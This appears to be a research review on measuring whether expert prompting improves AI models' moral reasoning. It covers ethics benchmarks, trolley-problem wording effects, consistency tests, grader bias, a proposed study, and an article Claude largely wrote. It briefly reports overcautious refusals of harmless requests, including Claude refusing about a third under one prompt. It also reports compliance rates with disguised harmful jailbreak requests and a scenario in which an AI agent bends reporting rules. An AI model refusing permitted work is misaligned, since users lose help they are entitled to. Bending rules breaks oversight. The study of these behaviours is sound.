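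This matters most for the prompts with examples. The five examples come from the same dataset as the test questions, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the scores. A model could learn from AITA examples where that forum draws the line between the verdicts "the author" and "everybody", and so predict its verdicts better without understanding the conflicts any better. Gemini's scores did improve, but the improvement may be mostly in predicting Reddit's verdicts.

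ETHICS labels are less open to this objection, since the scenarios are short and most people would probably agree about them. But for the same reason, a high score is weak evidence of how a model would handle a hard question.

### The combined score

Thomas and colleagues also combine the measures into one score, which is clearly higher for the prompts with examples. They first rescale each measure so that the lowest result is 0 and the highest is 1. The competence score, M, is the average of the three moral tests. The safety score, S, is the average of two rates from WildJailbreak: how often the model avoids complying with harmful requests, and how often it answers harmless ones. The combined score is the harmonic mean of M and S, 2MS/(M + S), which is low if either one is low.

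| Method | Competence | Safety | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.802 |
| Five examples with short reasons | 0.966 | 0.686 | 0.802 |
| Role | 0.932 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Plain instruction | 0.847 | 0.358 | 0.504 |
| Self-correction | 0.143 | 0.500 | 0.222 |
| Thought experiment | 0.129 | 0.647 | 0.215 |

Most of the examples' advantage over the plain instruction comes from higher safety scores. With the five examples' safety score and its own competence score of 0.847, the plain instruction would have a combined score of about 0.76. With the examples' competence score and its own safety score, it would reach only 0.52. For Gemini, examples with reasons cut compliance with harmful requests from about 70% to 9%. This reduction is useful, but recognizing a disguised harmful request is a different skill from reasoning about a moral question.

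When Claude reasoned through stated values, it complied with only 5% of harmful requests, but it also refused about a third of the harmless ones, which a single safety score would not show.

### Why elaborate prompts did worse

The multi-stage methods were inaccurate and used many tokens. The thought experiment method averaged about 12,500 tokens per item, compared with roughly 1,200 for giving the model five examples and 572 for assigning it a role. Thomas and colleagues suggest that as a model writes more, its own text builds up and it loses track of the original question, but they did not test this explanation.

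The labels may also record quick reactions, so that a model that deliberates for longer finds considerations the labelers ignored. This may explain some of the lost points, but it can't plausibly explain Claude's fall from 93.7% to 72.7% under self-correction, because the scenarios are too simple for the labelers to have been wrong about a fifth of them. A more likely cause is the request to look for mistakes, which encourages a model to find one even when its answer was right. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they had models argue for the opposite view and then answer again.

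The thought experiment did help on WildJailbreak, where GPT-4.1 complied with 16% of harmful requests, its lowest rate, compared with 30% under the next best method. Asking about intent and foreseeable harm seems to help a model recognize disguised harmful requests, even if it works poorly for judging whether an everyday act is acceptable.

These results don't show that expert prompting fails in ethics, because all ten methods are general templates that someone can apply to any question without reading it. A philosopher who asks for the most damaging objection to a precisely stated position is tailoring her prompt to the question, and she wants an argument rather than a one-word verdict.

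### Longer answers and higher ratings

In *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) evaluated models' explanations, because an answer key of verdicts can't be used to credit a good argument. Their audit has five dimensions: analytic quality, breadth of ethical considerations, depth of explanation, consistency and decisiveness. They wrote six new dilemmas, so that models couldn't repeat published discussions, and gave them to seven models. GPT-4o rated every model's answers from 0 to 100, including its own, which it ranked first. The models mostly chose the same options, so the ratings largely reflect how they explained their choices.

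Neuman and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting and models built for reasoning do significantly better on the audit. In one comparison, GPT-4 averaged 65.5, the reasoning model o1 averaged 89.0, and OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports, averaged 98.0. These are different systems, so the comparison doesn't show how prompting affects a single model. Their answers also differed in length, at 529, 1,512 and 9,765 words respectively.

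DeepSeek's two models are a useful comparison because their answers were almost equally long. The reasoning model R1 wrote 1,163 words and scored 93.2, while the ordinary model V3 wrote 1,139 words and scored 94.8, so reasoning brought no gain here. Neuman and colleagues report that controlling for word count did not significantly change the ranking of the original seven models. But they also accept that ratings depend on how much detail a model provides, so a terse model may get a low rating for its style.

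Scores also aren't stable across question sets. R1 averaged 73.0 on the six new dilemmas, the lowest of the seven models, but 93.2 on the questions used to compare it with V3. That 20-point gap is about as large as the improvement from GPT-4 to o1. The audit is therefore weak evidence that reasoning improves moral arguments, and hardly any evidence about prompts.

### Expert roles

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, describes experiments that gave six models expert roles and asked them nearly 200 PhD-level questions and 300 more of similar difficulty, in fields such as science, engineering and law. Expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the expertise matched the subject. Telling the models to answer like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. Some models given the wrong specialty declined to answer on the grounds that they lacked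 the expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, limits the conclusion to factual work. A lawyer and a doctor will name the same capital of the United Kingdom, so the role shouldn't matter. It might matter in ethics, since a model can reach different verdicts when told to play different kinds of moral philosopher, as in Lee and colleagues' dilemmas. But prompting a model for a Kantian verdict instead of a utilitarian one doesn't in itself make the verdict better reasoned.

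The results on ETHICS fit the Wharton finding fairly well. Assigning a role lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for GPT-4.1, 1.0 for Claude and 0.3 for Gemini. On Scruples, GPT-4.1 did best when assigned a role, but that prompt also specified what the model should value. "You are an expert ethicist" probably does little for the quality of an argument, since it gives the model no information about the question or what a good answer would contain.

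### The trolley problem and a change of wording

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to both than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. They took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

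Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and then varied the prompt. The original wording was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by an instruction to answer only yes or no and give the number of deaths. One variant put "No" before "Yes", another described the scenario in full, and a third asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" Each percentage below is the share of 100 replies that answered "yes":

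| Prompt | GPT-4o, trolley | o3, trolley | GPT-4o, footbridge | o3-mini, footbridge | GPT-4o-mini, footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 86 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| "No or Yes" | 14 | 94 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Scenario described | 100 | 94 | 0 | 71 | 0 |
| "Morally permissible" | 99 | 97 | 0 | 53 | 92 |

A few words therefore moved GPT-4o from 14% to 99% "yes" on the trolley problem. Himmelreich attributes the 14% to safety refusals, because "Should I?" is a request for advice and the model often avoided giving any. Of the 100 replies to the original prompt, 14 were "yes", 17 were "no", and 69 were refusals or gave no clear answer. Refusals can't fully explain the change, because even if all 69 had become "yes", the total would be 83. At least 16 of the 99 must therefore reflect a change from "no" to "yes". The request for advice can't fully explain it either, because the variant with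 the full description also used "Should I?" and got "yes" every time.

The two questions also differ in meaning, because an act can be permissible without being what someone ought to do. A person could therefore answer them differently without contradicting herself. Many philosophers who reject utilitarianism think it is permissible to pull the lever, whereas utilitarians think it is required, so answering "yes" to the question about permissibility isn't distinctively utilitarian. Himmelreich himself doubts that trolley answers reveal a commitment to utilitarianism.

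The new wording changed GPT-4o's verdict, but there is no evidence that it improved the model's reasoning. Every clear answer consisted only of a yes or no and a number, so there was no argument to assess. Such answers are also easy to overinterpret. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to every version of the trolley question, even one in which Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". Researchers could test the model's reasoning by asking it why pulling the lever differs from pushing someone off a bridge and grading its explanation.

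Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's answers changed over nine days, even though the model version and the prompt stayed the same. It answered "yes" to the original trolley question 30% of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14% of the time nine days later. OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or another part of the system that delivers the model's answers. An experimenter who tested a plain prompt one week and an expert prompt the next could mistake such a change for a 16-point elicitation gap, so it is safer to alternate the prompts within a single session.

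### Consistency as a test without an answer key

Consistency tests compare a model's answers with each other instead of with an answer key, so Himmelreich could show that GPT-4o's answers were unreliable without deciding whether anyone should pull the lever. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. A model that contradicts itself on 28% of pairs must therefore be wrong on at least 14% of the individual questions.

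The simplest test is to reword a question. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) gave eight models dilemmas that set one value against another, each in five versions. Depending on the model, all five answers matched in 57% to 69% of cases. Choosing at random between two options would produce a match in about 6%. Models were most consistent when the values were very different, such as pleasure and concern for everyone's welfare, and least consistent when they were closely related, such as security and concern for everyone's welfare. The wording might well sway a model that has no strong preference between two options, as it might sway a person.

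*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) defines conceptual self-consistency as the rate at which a model's use of a concept agrees with its later evaluation of that use. In philosophy, an evaluator might ask a model for an argument that begs the question (assumes its own conclusion), then show the model that argument and ask whether it begs the question. If the model answers "no", it has either written a bad example or misjudged a good one.

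Tests based on rewording assume that the versions are equivalent, which is sometimes itself a philosophical question. Lee and colleagues count a model as inconsistent if it would not permit a friend to kill a suffering deer but also would not stop a friend from killing one. Someone who thinks people should stay out of such decisions could defend both answers. Logical constraints avoid this problem because they hold under any moral view.

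### ACCoRD

Cooper and colleagues built ACCoRD from logical constraints. It is one of the three tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Models answer its questions with numerical probabilities or preference rankings. Models also wrote nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, which an automated process checked. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only these count toward the index.

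One constraint is that a claim must be at least as probable as the same claim combined with another, or P(A) ≥ P(A and B). Let A be "free will is compatible with determinism" and B be "some criminals deserve to suffer". Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.40, and a separate instance of the same model gives "A and B" a probability of 0.50. These probabilities are inconsistent, because A is true in every situation where both claims are true. We can detect this mistake without knowing whether free will is compatible with determinism.

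Bets show how serious it is. If the model treats its probabilities as fair prices, it will sell a ticket that pays $1 if A is true for 40 cents, and buy a ticket that pays $1 if both are true for 50 cents. Someone who takes the other side of both trades starts with a profit of 10 cents and can't lose it:

| What is true | Received on the first ticket | Paid on the second ticket | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
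| A and B | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| A but not B | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| Not A | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit, which shows how badly a model has broken the rules of probability, not just whether it has. In the example, no coherent pair of probabilities comes within 5 percentage points of both of the model's answers.

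Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to forecasts about stock returns and found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details could increase about tenfold. Incoherence also increased when the events had richer logical relationships, perhaps because these allow more ways to go wrong. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.40, "A and B" 0.30 and "A but not B" 0.25. Neither combination is more probable than A, so the answers pass the simple test. But the two combinations cover every way in which A could be true, so their probabilities should add up to 0.40, not 0.55. The method would also work on moral claims, since it doesn't require knowing how anything turns out.

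A score of 100 on ACCoRD means perfect consistency. As of August 2026, the best models were well below that, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would reach it. Claude Opus 5's score of 73.6 on the overall index gives a rough idea of the gap. If it got nearly full marks on DTBench, as the leading models do, its weighted average on LMCA and ACCoRD would be about 67, with LMCA counting three times as much.

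### How consistent answers can be wrong

Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that a model's reasoning about them can't be trusted by default. But consistency doesn't show that the reasoning can be trusted. A model could be certain that only its user's pleasure matters and draw every implication correctly, giving a probability of 1 to each claim that follows from this theory and 0 to each claim that conflicts with it. It would give terrible moral advice even though its probabilities satisfied every logical constraint.

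A model can pass a self-consistency test while misunderstanding the concept being tested. For example, many people use "begs the question" to mean "raises the question". A model that made the same mistake could write an argument that merely raises a question, then confirm that it begs the question. A model that agrees with whatever it has written could also pass.

Some forms of consistency are very easy to achieve. A model that answers 0.5 to every question always satisfies P(A) ≥ P(A and B), but it fails when the probabilities of "A and B" and "A but not B" have to add up to the probability of A. This is a good reason to use many types of constraint. Even then, training a model on consistency alone might produce one that holds simple views rigidly. Philosophers often make progress by noticing that their principles conflict with their judgments about cases, and a model could avoid such conflicts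 by having very few judgments.

### Whether skilled prompts make moral answers more consistent

ETHICS-Contrast comes closest to testing this across several prompts and models. Thomas and colleagues report how much accuracy changed from the original scenarios to the edited pairs. GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped least, by 1.5 to 2.5 points, when the prompt gave it a role, told it to "think step by step" or included five examples. The paper's conclusion that examples consistently make moral judgments more stable seems too strong. No method was among the best three for more than two of the four models, and five examples without reasons were among the best three only for GPT-4.1 and Claude. DeepSeek's best three included the plain instruction.

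A small drop can also be misleading. Reasoning through stated values gave Gemini the smallest drop, 2 points, but its accuracy started at only 88.3% and ended at about 86%. Listing criteria first lowered its accuracy by about 4 points, from 92.8% to about 89%. Claude's accuracy even rose by 9 points under self-correction, because it had done so badly on the original scenarios. A better measure would be the share of pairs on which the model correctly changed or kept its verdict. This would require a judgment about whether each edit matters, but no labels for the individual scenarios.

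Lee and colleagues counted contradictions directly and found that some of their prompts reduced them while others made them more common. In Himmelreich's tests, the reasoning models were much more consistent than GPT-4o across the four trolley prompts but less consistent on the footbridge case, where o3-mini's share of "yes" answers ranged from 2% to 71% while GPT-4o's stayed at 0%. Extra reasoning, whether from a prompt or from training, seems to make moral answers more consistent in some cases and less consistent in others.

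In all three studies the researchers used fixed wordings, and none tried prompts that a moral philosopher had developed for the purpose. ACCoRD's 567 checked constraints would suit such an experiment. A philosopher could write general instructions without seeing the questions, and the same model could then answer with and without the instructions. Each question would have to go to a separate instance, because a model that sees A and "A and B" together can adjust one number to fit the other without thinking about either claim. The same instructions should also be tried on LMCA, to see whether they bring the model's ratings of arguments closer to the experts' or only make its answers more consistent.

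## Whether graders can see a difference in quality

Consistency can be tested without a grader, but showing that a skilled prompt produced a better argument requires one. If graders miss a real improvement, the elicitation gap looks smaller than it is. If they reward polish, the gap can look large even when the reasoning is no better.

### A model judge and seven readers

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (September 2026) tested a model judge on 97 short stories that people had already rated for psychological depth, which covers qualities such as authenticity, empathy and narrative complexity. The researchers tried several models and prompts as judges and combined the best ones. The combined judge's scores had a correlation of 0.646 with the human ratings. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same stories to choose the judges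 and to test them.

They then gave the judge 60 new pairs of stories. In each pair, a reasoning model wrote one story and an ordinary model wrote the other, from the same premise and with almost the same prompt. Seven students of English and psychology read the pairs without knowing which model wrote which story.

| Pairing (20 pairs each) | Readers' votes for the reasoning model (%) | Pairs in which the judge scored it higher |
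|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0 | 20 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9 | 19 |

The study describes the readers as "at chance", which fits the finding that two readers made the same choice 53.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. That description is a little too strong for GPT-5, since the margins of error for both GPT-5 pairings exclude 50%. But readers preferred GPT-5 only modestly, while the judge preferred it unanimously. The judge also favored DeepSeek-R1, which readers liked slightly less than V3 if anything.

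A judge can agree well with people on one set of texts and still favor style over quality on another. Suppose its score is a story's true quality plus a bonus of 0.3 for short sentences. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and half the stories have short sentences, the judge's scores will have a correlation of 0.99 with true quality. Now suppose the judge compares pairs of closely matched stories, where the difference in true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.15, and one story in each pair has short sentences. The judge will pick that story about 98% of the time, although it is better only half the time.

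Something like this may have happened with the real judge. Its scores for how engaging a story was correlated at −0.70 with average sentence length, and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. That doesn't prove sentence length caused the preference. Adding more judges wouldn't have revealed the problem, because all five versions the researchers tried favored the reasoning models.

These results may apply less to arguments, because different readers can reasonably want different things from a story. The experts who rated critiques for LMCA agreed with each other much more than these readers did. The fiction study also compared models rather than prompts, so it didn't measure an elicitation gap. But the same thing could happen with arguments whenever the answers being compared differ in style, and an expert's prompt usually changes the style. An untrained Qwen gave high marks to weak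 model-written critiques, which suggests that model judges of arguments are vulnerable too.

### Users who rate what they expected

People who use a model are biased in a different way. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models. A web page first described the model either accurately or as a stronger or weaker member of the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, draft a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

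Before using the model, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average if they expected a stronger model than the one they got, and 4.79 if they expected a weaker one. Using the model narrowed this difference but did not remove it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model they used, not on how it had been described. Quality did not predict how people's impressions of the model changed, but whether it had met their expectations did, as did how much their confidence in working with it had grown.

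GPT-5 graded the finished work, so the quality scores are a model's judgments, and errors in them would make any link with people's impressions look weaker than it is. The participants also rated the model as a whole and did not compare particular answers. Even so, the result is a good reason not to let people grade answers to their own prompts, because a philosopher who has spent ten hours on a prompt expects a better answer and may well see one even if the answer is no better.

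Expectations also affected how people prompted. On the acronym task, people who believed they had a stronger model sent more, shorter messages, while those who believed they had a weaker one wrote longer messages and worked with it more collaboratively. An experiment on elicitation should therefore tell all prompters the same thing about the model.

### Blind graders without expertise

Hiding the source of an answer removes these expectations, but it doesn't help graders who can't recognize good reasoning. In the two experiments by Kilov and colleagues, nearly 1,200 members of the public compared pairs of moral analyses without knowing who had written them. The second experiment included analyses by professional moral philosophers, which the graders didn't find significantly better than those by members of the public in any of five respects, including how well they identified what mattered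 and how clearly they reached a conclusion.

Perhaps the philosophers were no better at everyday dilemmas. The researchers also picked the best of several answers from each group, which may have reduced the difference. Or the graders may not have been able to tell what was better about the philosophers' answers, in which case they couldn't detect an elicitation gap either.

On average, 73% of graders in that experiment sided with the majority. About nine people judged each comparison, and nine people flipping coins would produce an average majority of 64%. Kilov and colleagues confirmed that the agreement was better than chance, but it was not much better.

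Every model in these experiments ran on its default settings and received one fixed prompt. The prompt asked the same five questions that the human participants answered, such as which features of the case were morally relevant and how much weight each deserved, so it gave more guidance than a bare question would. Because each model received only one prompt, the experiments could compare models with people but could not detect a gap between a model's default reasoning and its reasoning under expert prompting.

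### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Only 13 tested whether a model could be steered toward a different moral outlook, for instance by a prompt. None checked whether a model's stated reasons were the real basis for its verdict.

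In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell and colleagues propose replacing the answer key with a standard of reasonableness. A reasonable model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. This standard works for deciding whether a model is good enough to give advice, but it is less suited to measuring differences in quality, because a bland survey of views and a penetrating objection could both count as reasonable. They also suggest breaking moral reasoning into steps and comparing models with human experts at each step, which would reveal more. The paper is a survey and includes no prompting experiments or measurements of its own.

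A roadmap in *Nature* by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) separates moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on it, explained the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026). Evaluators would write scenarios that models have not seen, then vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. Evaluators would also repeat each scenario with different wordings and answer formats.

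The roadmap proposes tests and doesn't report an experiment with prompts, so it can't show a gap either. But its method would give graders something more definite to look for than general quality. An evaluator could ask questions with and without an expert's prompt, and count how often answers change when a relevant detail changes and how often they change when an irrelevant one does. A good prompt should make answers respond more often to relevant changes without making them respond more often to irrelevant ones.

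*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) puts part of the roadmap into practice. Nine models answered 200 ambiguous dilemmas. A model judge identified the type of argument in each answer, such as an appeal to consequences, and wrote critical questions suited to that type. The original model then answered them. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored whether the original model's claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

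The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defense had failed on any point. That is well above the 70% or so expected if each judge had failed 18.2% of defenses, the actual share, at random. But the judges may not have been measuring the quality of reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 1.0%. The weak defenses contained more words such as "might" and more expressions of doubt, but outright contradictions were rare. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one. Telling a model to commit itself could therefore raise its score without improving its reasoning, and a philosopher who asked for honest concessions could lower it. Both judges were also among the models tested, although GPT-5.4 scored Claude's defenses about as harshly as Claude itself did.

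The study got answers from each model in only one way, so it could not detect a difference between default and expert prompting. Running the same cross-examination on default and expert-prompted answers would be easy, but the scoring of hedges would need fixing first.

### MoReBench

*MoReBench* (2025), whose rubrics Zhu and Lazar reexamined, is the largest attempt to score moral reasoning against experts' criteria. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In one scenario, someone wonders whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

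Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, with weights from −3 for something critically detrimental to +3 for something critically important. A second expert reviewed each rubric. A model judge, GPT-oss-120b, then decided which criteria a response met. The main results cover 14 models on 500 scenarios:

| What the criteria cover | Average satisfied (%) | Lowest model (%) | Highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
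| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Clear reasoning | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| Helpful recommendations | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

Scale Labs, which helped make the benchmark, concludes that models have learned to follow safety rules without learning to reason soundly. The table does not fully support this conclusion, because its scores are for the models' thinking traces, not the answers users see. A trace may contain only a plan. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it should provide a balanced analysis and practical solutions but gave no solutions, though these may have been in the answer. For closed models such as GPT-5, the researchers generally had only summaries of the traces.

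The researchers tested their grading method. Two human experts agreed well on which criteria a response met, and the judge matched human labels with an F1 score of about 76%, where 100% is perfect. *Notes on MoReBench* calls this "good, but far from perfect" and adds that the rubrics can somewhat separate good reasoning from bad. For 30 scenarios, experts also wrote high-quality answers that argued for opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the rubrics did not noticeably favor either side, though 30 scenarios are too few to rule out a small bias.

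Even these expert answers, about 500 words long, scored well below the maximum, which matters for interpreting the models' scores. Lazar argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that a score of 60% or 70% can't be interpreted without knowing how people would do on the same task. Zhu and Lazar recommend giving people and models the same moral-analysis task.

MoReBench gave each model a scenario and asked for a moral analysis, but didn't compare prompts, so its published results can't show an elicitation gap. Researchers could use its criteria to detect one by running the same model once with a bare question and once with an expert's prompt. They would first have to deal with several sources of error that also affect most other grading methods.

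### What can distort the comparison

The first is length, because a longer response has more chances to satisfy a criterion. MoReBench therefore also reports a corrected score, which is the average score divided by the average length in thousands of characters. Suppose a bare question produces 1,000-character answers that score 50%, and an expert's prompt produces 2,000-character answers that score 80%. The correction leaves the first score at 50% but lowers the second to 40%, so the expert's prompt goes from 30 points ahead to 10 points behind. A correction that can reverse the result is too crude for this purpose, so it is better to ask for answers of the same length under both prompts.

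Fluent writing is harder to control for. According to May, recent studies found that many people prefer AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even to that of *The New York Times*'s Ethicist column. Lazar is skeptical of such preferences because length and style often sway them. Kilov and colleagues suggest having a model rephrase the human answers, or people rephrase the models' answers, so that they all read alike. Researchers could do the same with default and expert-prompted answers. But rephrasing might repair a bad argument or damage a good one, so an expert would need to check a sample.

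Graders may also favor their own school of philosophy. A Kantian's prompt will probably ask for the kind of argument that Kantians value, so a Kantian grader may see a large improvement where a utilitarian does not. Models also argue better within some theories than others. When told to use a particular theory, they satisfied 65.9% of MoReBench's criteria for Kantian ethics, 64.8% for utilitarianism and 58.0% for virtue ethics. A study therefore needs graders from several schools and should report each grader's results as well as the average. In the story study, readers chose the reasoning model 55.2% of the time on average, but one reader chose it 80.0% of the time and another 36.7%.

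Finally, a model can score higher on a rubric just by following the prompt. Suppose a rubric has 23 equally weighted criteria, and four of them require the answer to name everyone affected, state the main conflict, list the options and recommend one. If answers usually omit these four things without an expert's prompt, a prompt that tells the model to include them adds about 17 points out of 100. The answers may be more useful, but the prompter decided what they should contain. This may explain some of the rise in scores in Zhu and Lazar's experiment, where models received the rubric writers' own instructions. Prompters shouldn't see the rubric, and researchers should report separately on any criteria that a prompt mentions.

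### A study that could measure the gap

A research team could avoid most of these problems with 240 new questions, half from practical ethics and half from other areas of philosophy. It would use one current model on its provider's standard settings and collect three answers to each question:

- **Default:** the model receives the bare question, worded as an ordinary user might type it.
- **Novice:** the model also receives general instructions from one of 12 people with no training in philosophy.
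- **Expert:** the model also receives general instructions from one of 12 philosophers.

Each prompter would have five hours and 20 practice questions, and would finalize their instructions before seeing any test questions. This prevents selection bias and makes it hard for prompters to supply the answers themselves. The team would use each prompter's instructions on 20 of the 240 questions.

Every prompt, including the bare question, would end with a request for about 500 words, which makes the default slightly artificial. To find out how much this matters, the team could collect answers to 40 of the bare questions without a length request and have graders compare them with the 500-word versions.

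The graders would be 18 philosophers from different schools who wrote none of the prompts. Three of them would compare each pair of answers, in random order and without labels, and choose the better argument or declare a tie. A tie would count as half a vote for each answer, so that indifference isn't counted as a preference. The graders would also score both answers from 0 to 1, because the share of wins shows how often one answer is better but not by how much.

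Two sets of 30 extra pairs would test the graders. In one set, the second answer would be a copy of the first with a serious flaw added, such as an objection that doesn't apply to the position as stated. In the other set, the second answer would be a more polished version of the same argument. Good graders should notice the flaws and have little preference for the polished versions.

Suppose that experts' prompts really do produce the better answer 60% of the time. Kilov and colleagues planned for a difference of this size, and it is close to readers' preference for GPT-5's stories over GPT-4o's. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, the number of independent verdicts needed is

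n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

Three graders' verdicts on the same pair aren't independent. If the correlation between graders is 0.3, meaning two graders agree about two-thirds of the time, the number of verdicts needed rises by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. The total is then about 310 verdicts, or 104 questions with three graders each.

This would be enough to evaluate one expert's prompt, but some experts write better prompts than others. Suppose the true win rates of their prompts have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With 12 experts, 240 questions and 720 verdicts, the standard error of the average win rate is

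√(0.24 × 1.6 / 720 + 0.08² / 12) ≈ 0.033

A true win rate of 60% would be about three standard errors above 50%, and the chance of detecting it would be roughly 80%, even after allowing for the small number of experts. Questions and experts contribute equally to the variance, so doubling the number of either would reduce it by only a quarter. Detecting a win rate of 55% would take about 780 independent verdicts, compared with 194 for 60%.

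At ten minutes per verdict, comparing expert and default answers would take 120 hours. Comparing expert, novice and default answers in all three pairings would take 360 hours. The extra pairs would add 50, for a total of 410 hours, or about 23 per grader. If the experts' prompts beat the default and the novices' prompts don't, skill in philosophy probably accounts for the gap. If both beat it by about the same amount, almost any extra guidance may be enough to improve the answers. A result near 50% would be informative only if the graders had noticed the planted flaws.

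## What philosophers have drawn out of models

No one seems to have run an experiment of that kind, so the evidence on expert elicitation in philosophy comes from individual projects and small studies. In an early study, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and kept four of the model's answers to each, without selecting for quality. Readers tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five. Experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, above the 20% expected from guessing but below the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

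The test measured how well the fine-tuned model imitated Dennett, and a passage can sound like him without containing a good argument. But the test used four unselected answers per question, so it gives a fair picture of what the model usually wrote, which most later cases don't.

Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024). The philosophers did not find the models of the time useful for critical thinking, partly because the models had no memory or consistent beliefs of their own. Two years later, a philosopher got a leading journal to publish an article that a model had mostly written.

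### An article that Claude mostly wrote

The article appeared in the summer of 2026 in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a journal of moral and political philosophy. Its author was Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and the journal's editors knew how he had produced it. Goldstein compared his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" who writes with a PhD student in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest of the work.

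Goldstein is the only listed author, and the acknowledgments mention Claude. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), writes that Goldstein included a report on how he and Claude worked. The journal's editor in chief, Jason Brennan, explained that the publisher, Wiley, does not allow AI systems to be listed as authors.

Goldstein's post drew more than 340 comments in under six weeks. He had written that his goal is to discover new and important truths, and that using AI well helps him discover more of them. Some philosophers agreed. Others were furious, and a few wanted to quit their jobs and write slowly in the woods with pen and paper. Many also thought the article was wordy, complicated and clumsy. Svensson replies that this problem isn't new in philosophy, which is a reasonable defense of publishing the article. But if the critics are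 right, some of the model's usual style remained after a good deal of expert editing.

Later in August, the journal decided to ban AI-authored content. Seth Lazar, an associate editor who has coauthored several studies of models' moral reasoning, shared the new policy, which Daily Nous quotes in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. According to the policy, journals spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers. Researchers have many other ways to share knowledge but few ways to earn credentials, and an article that Claude mostly wrote is poor evidence of its human author's talent. This reason would apply equally to a brilliant article, so the ban doesn't imply that the editors thought Goldstein's was bad.

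The journal *Ethics* requires authors who submit AI-generated content to disclose which tools they used and how, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. A disclosure rule would be more useful than a ban for anyone trying to measure what models can do.

### How much of the quality was Claude's

"Mostly written by Claude" describes who produced the words, but the quality of an argument can depend on very few of them. Suppose an article's argument has ten steps, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. If errors are independent, 35% of its drafts will be sound. A supervisor who catches and fixes 80% of the errors raises that to 82%. He corrects less than one step per draft on average, so he might change only a few sentences, but more than half of the sound articles would have been unsound without his corrections.

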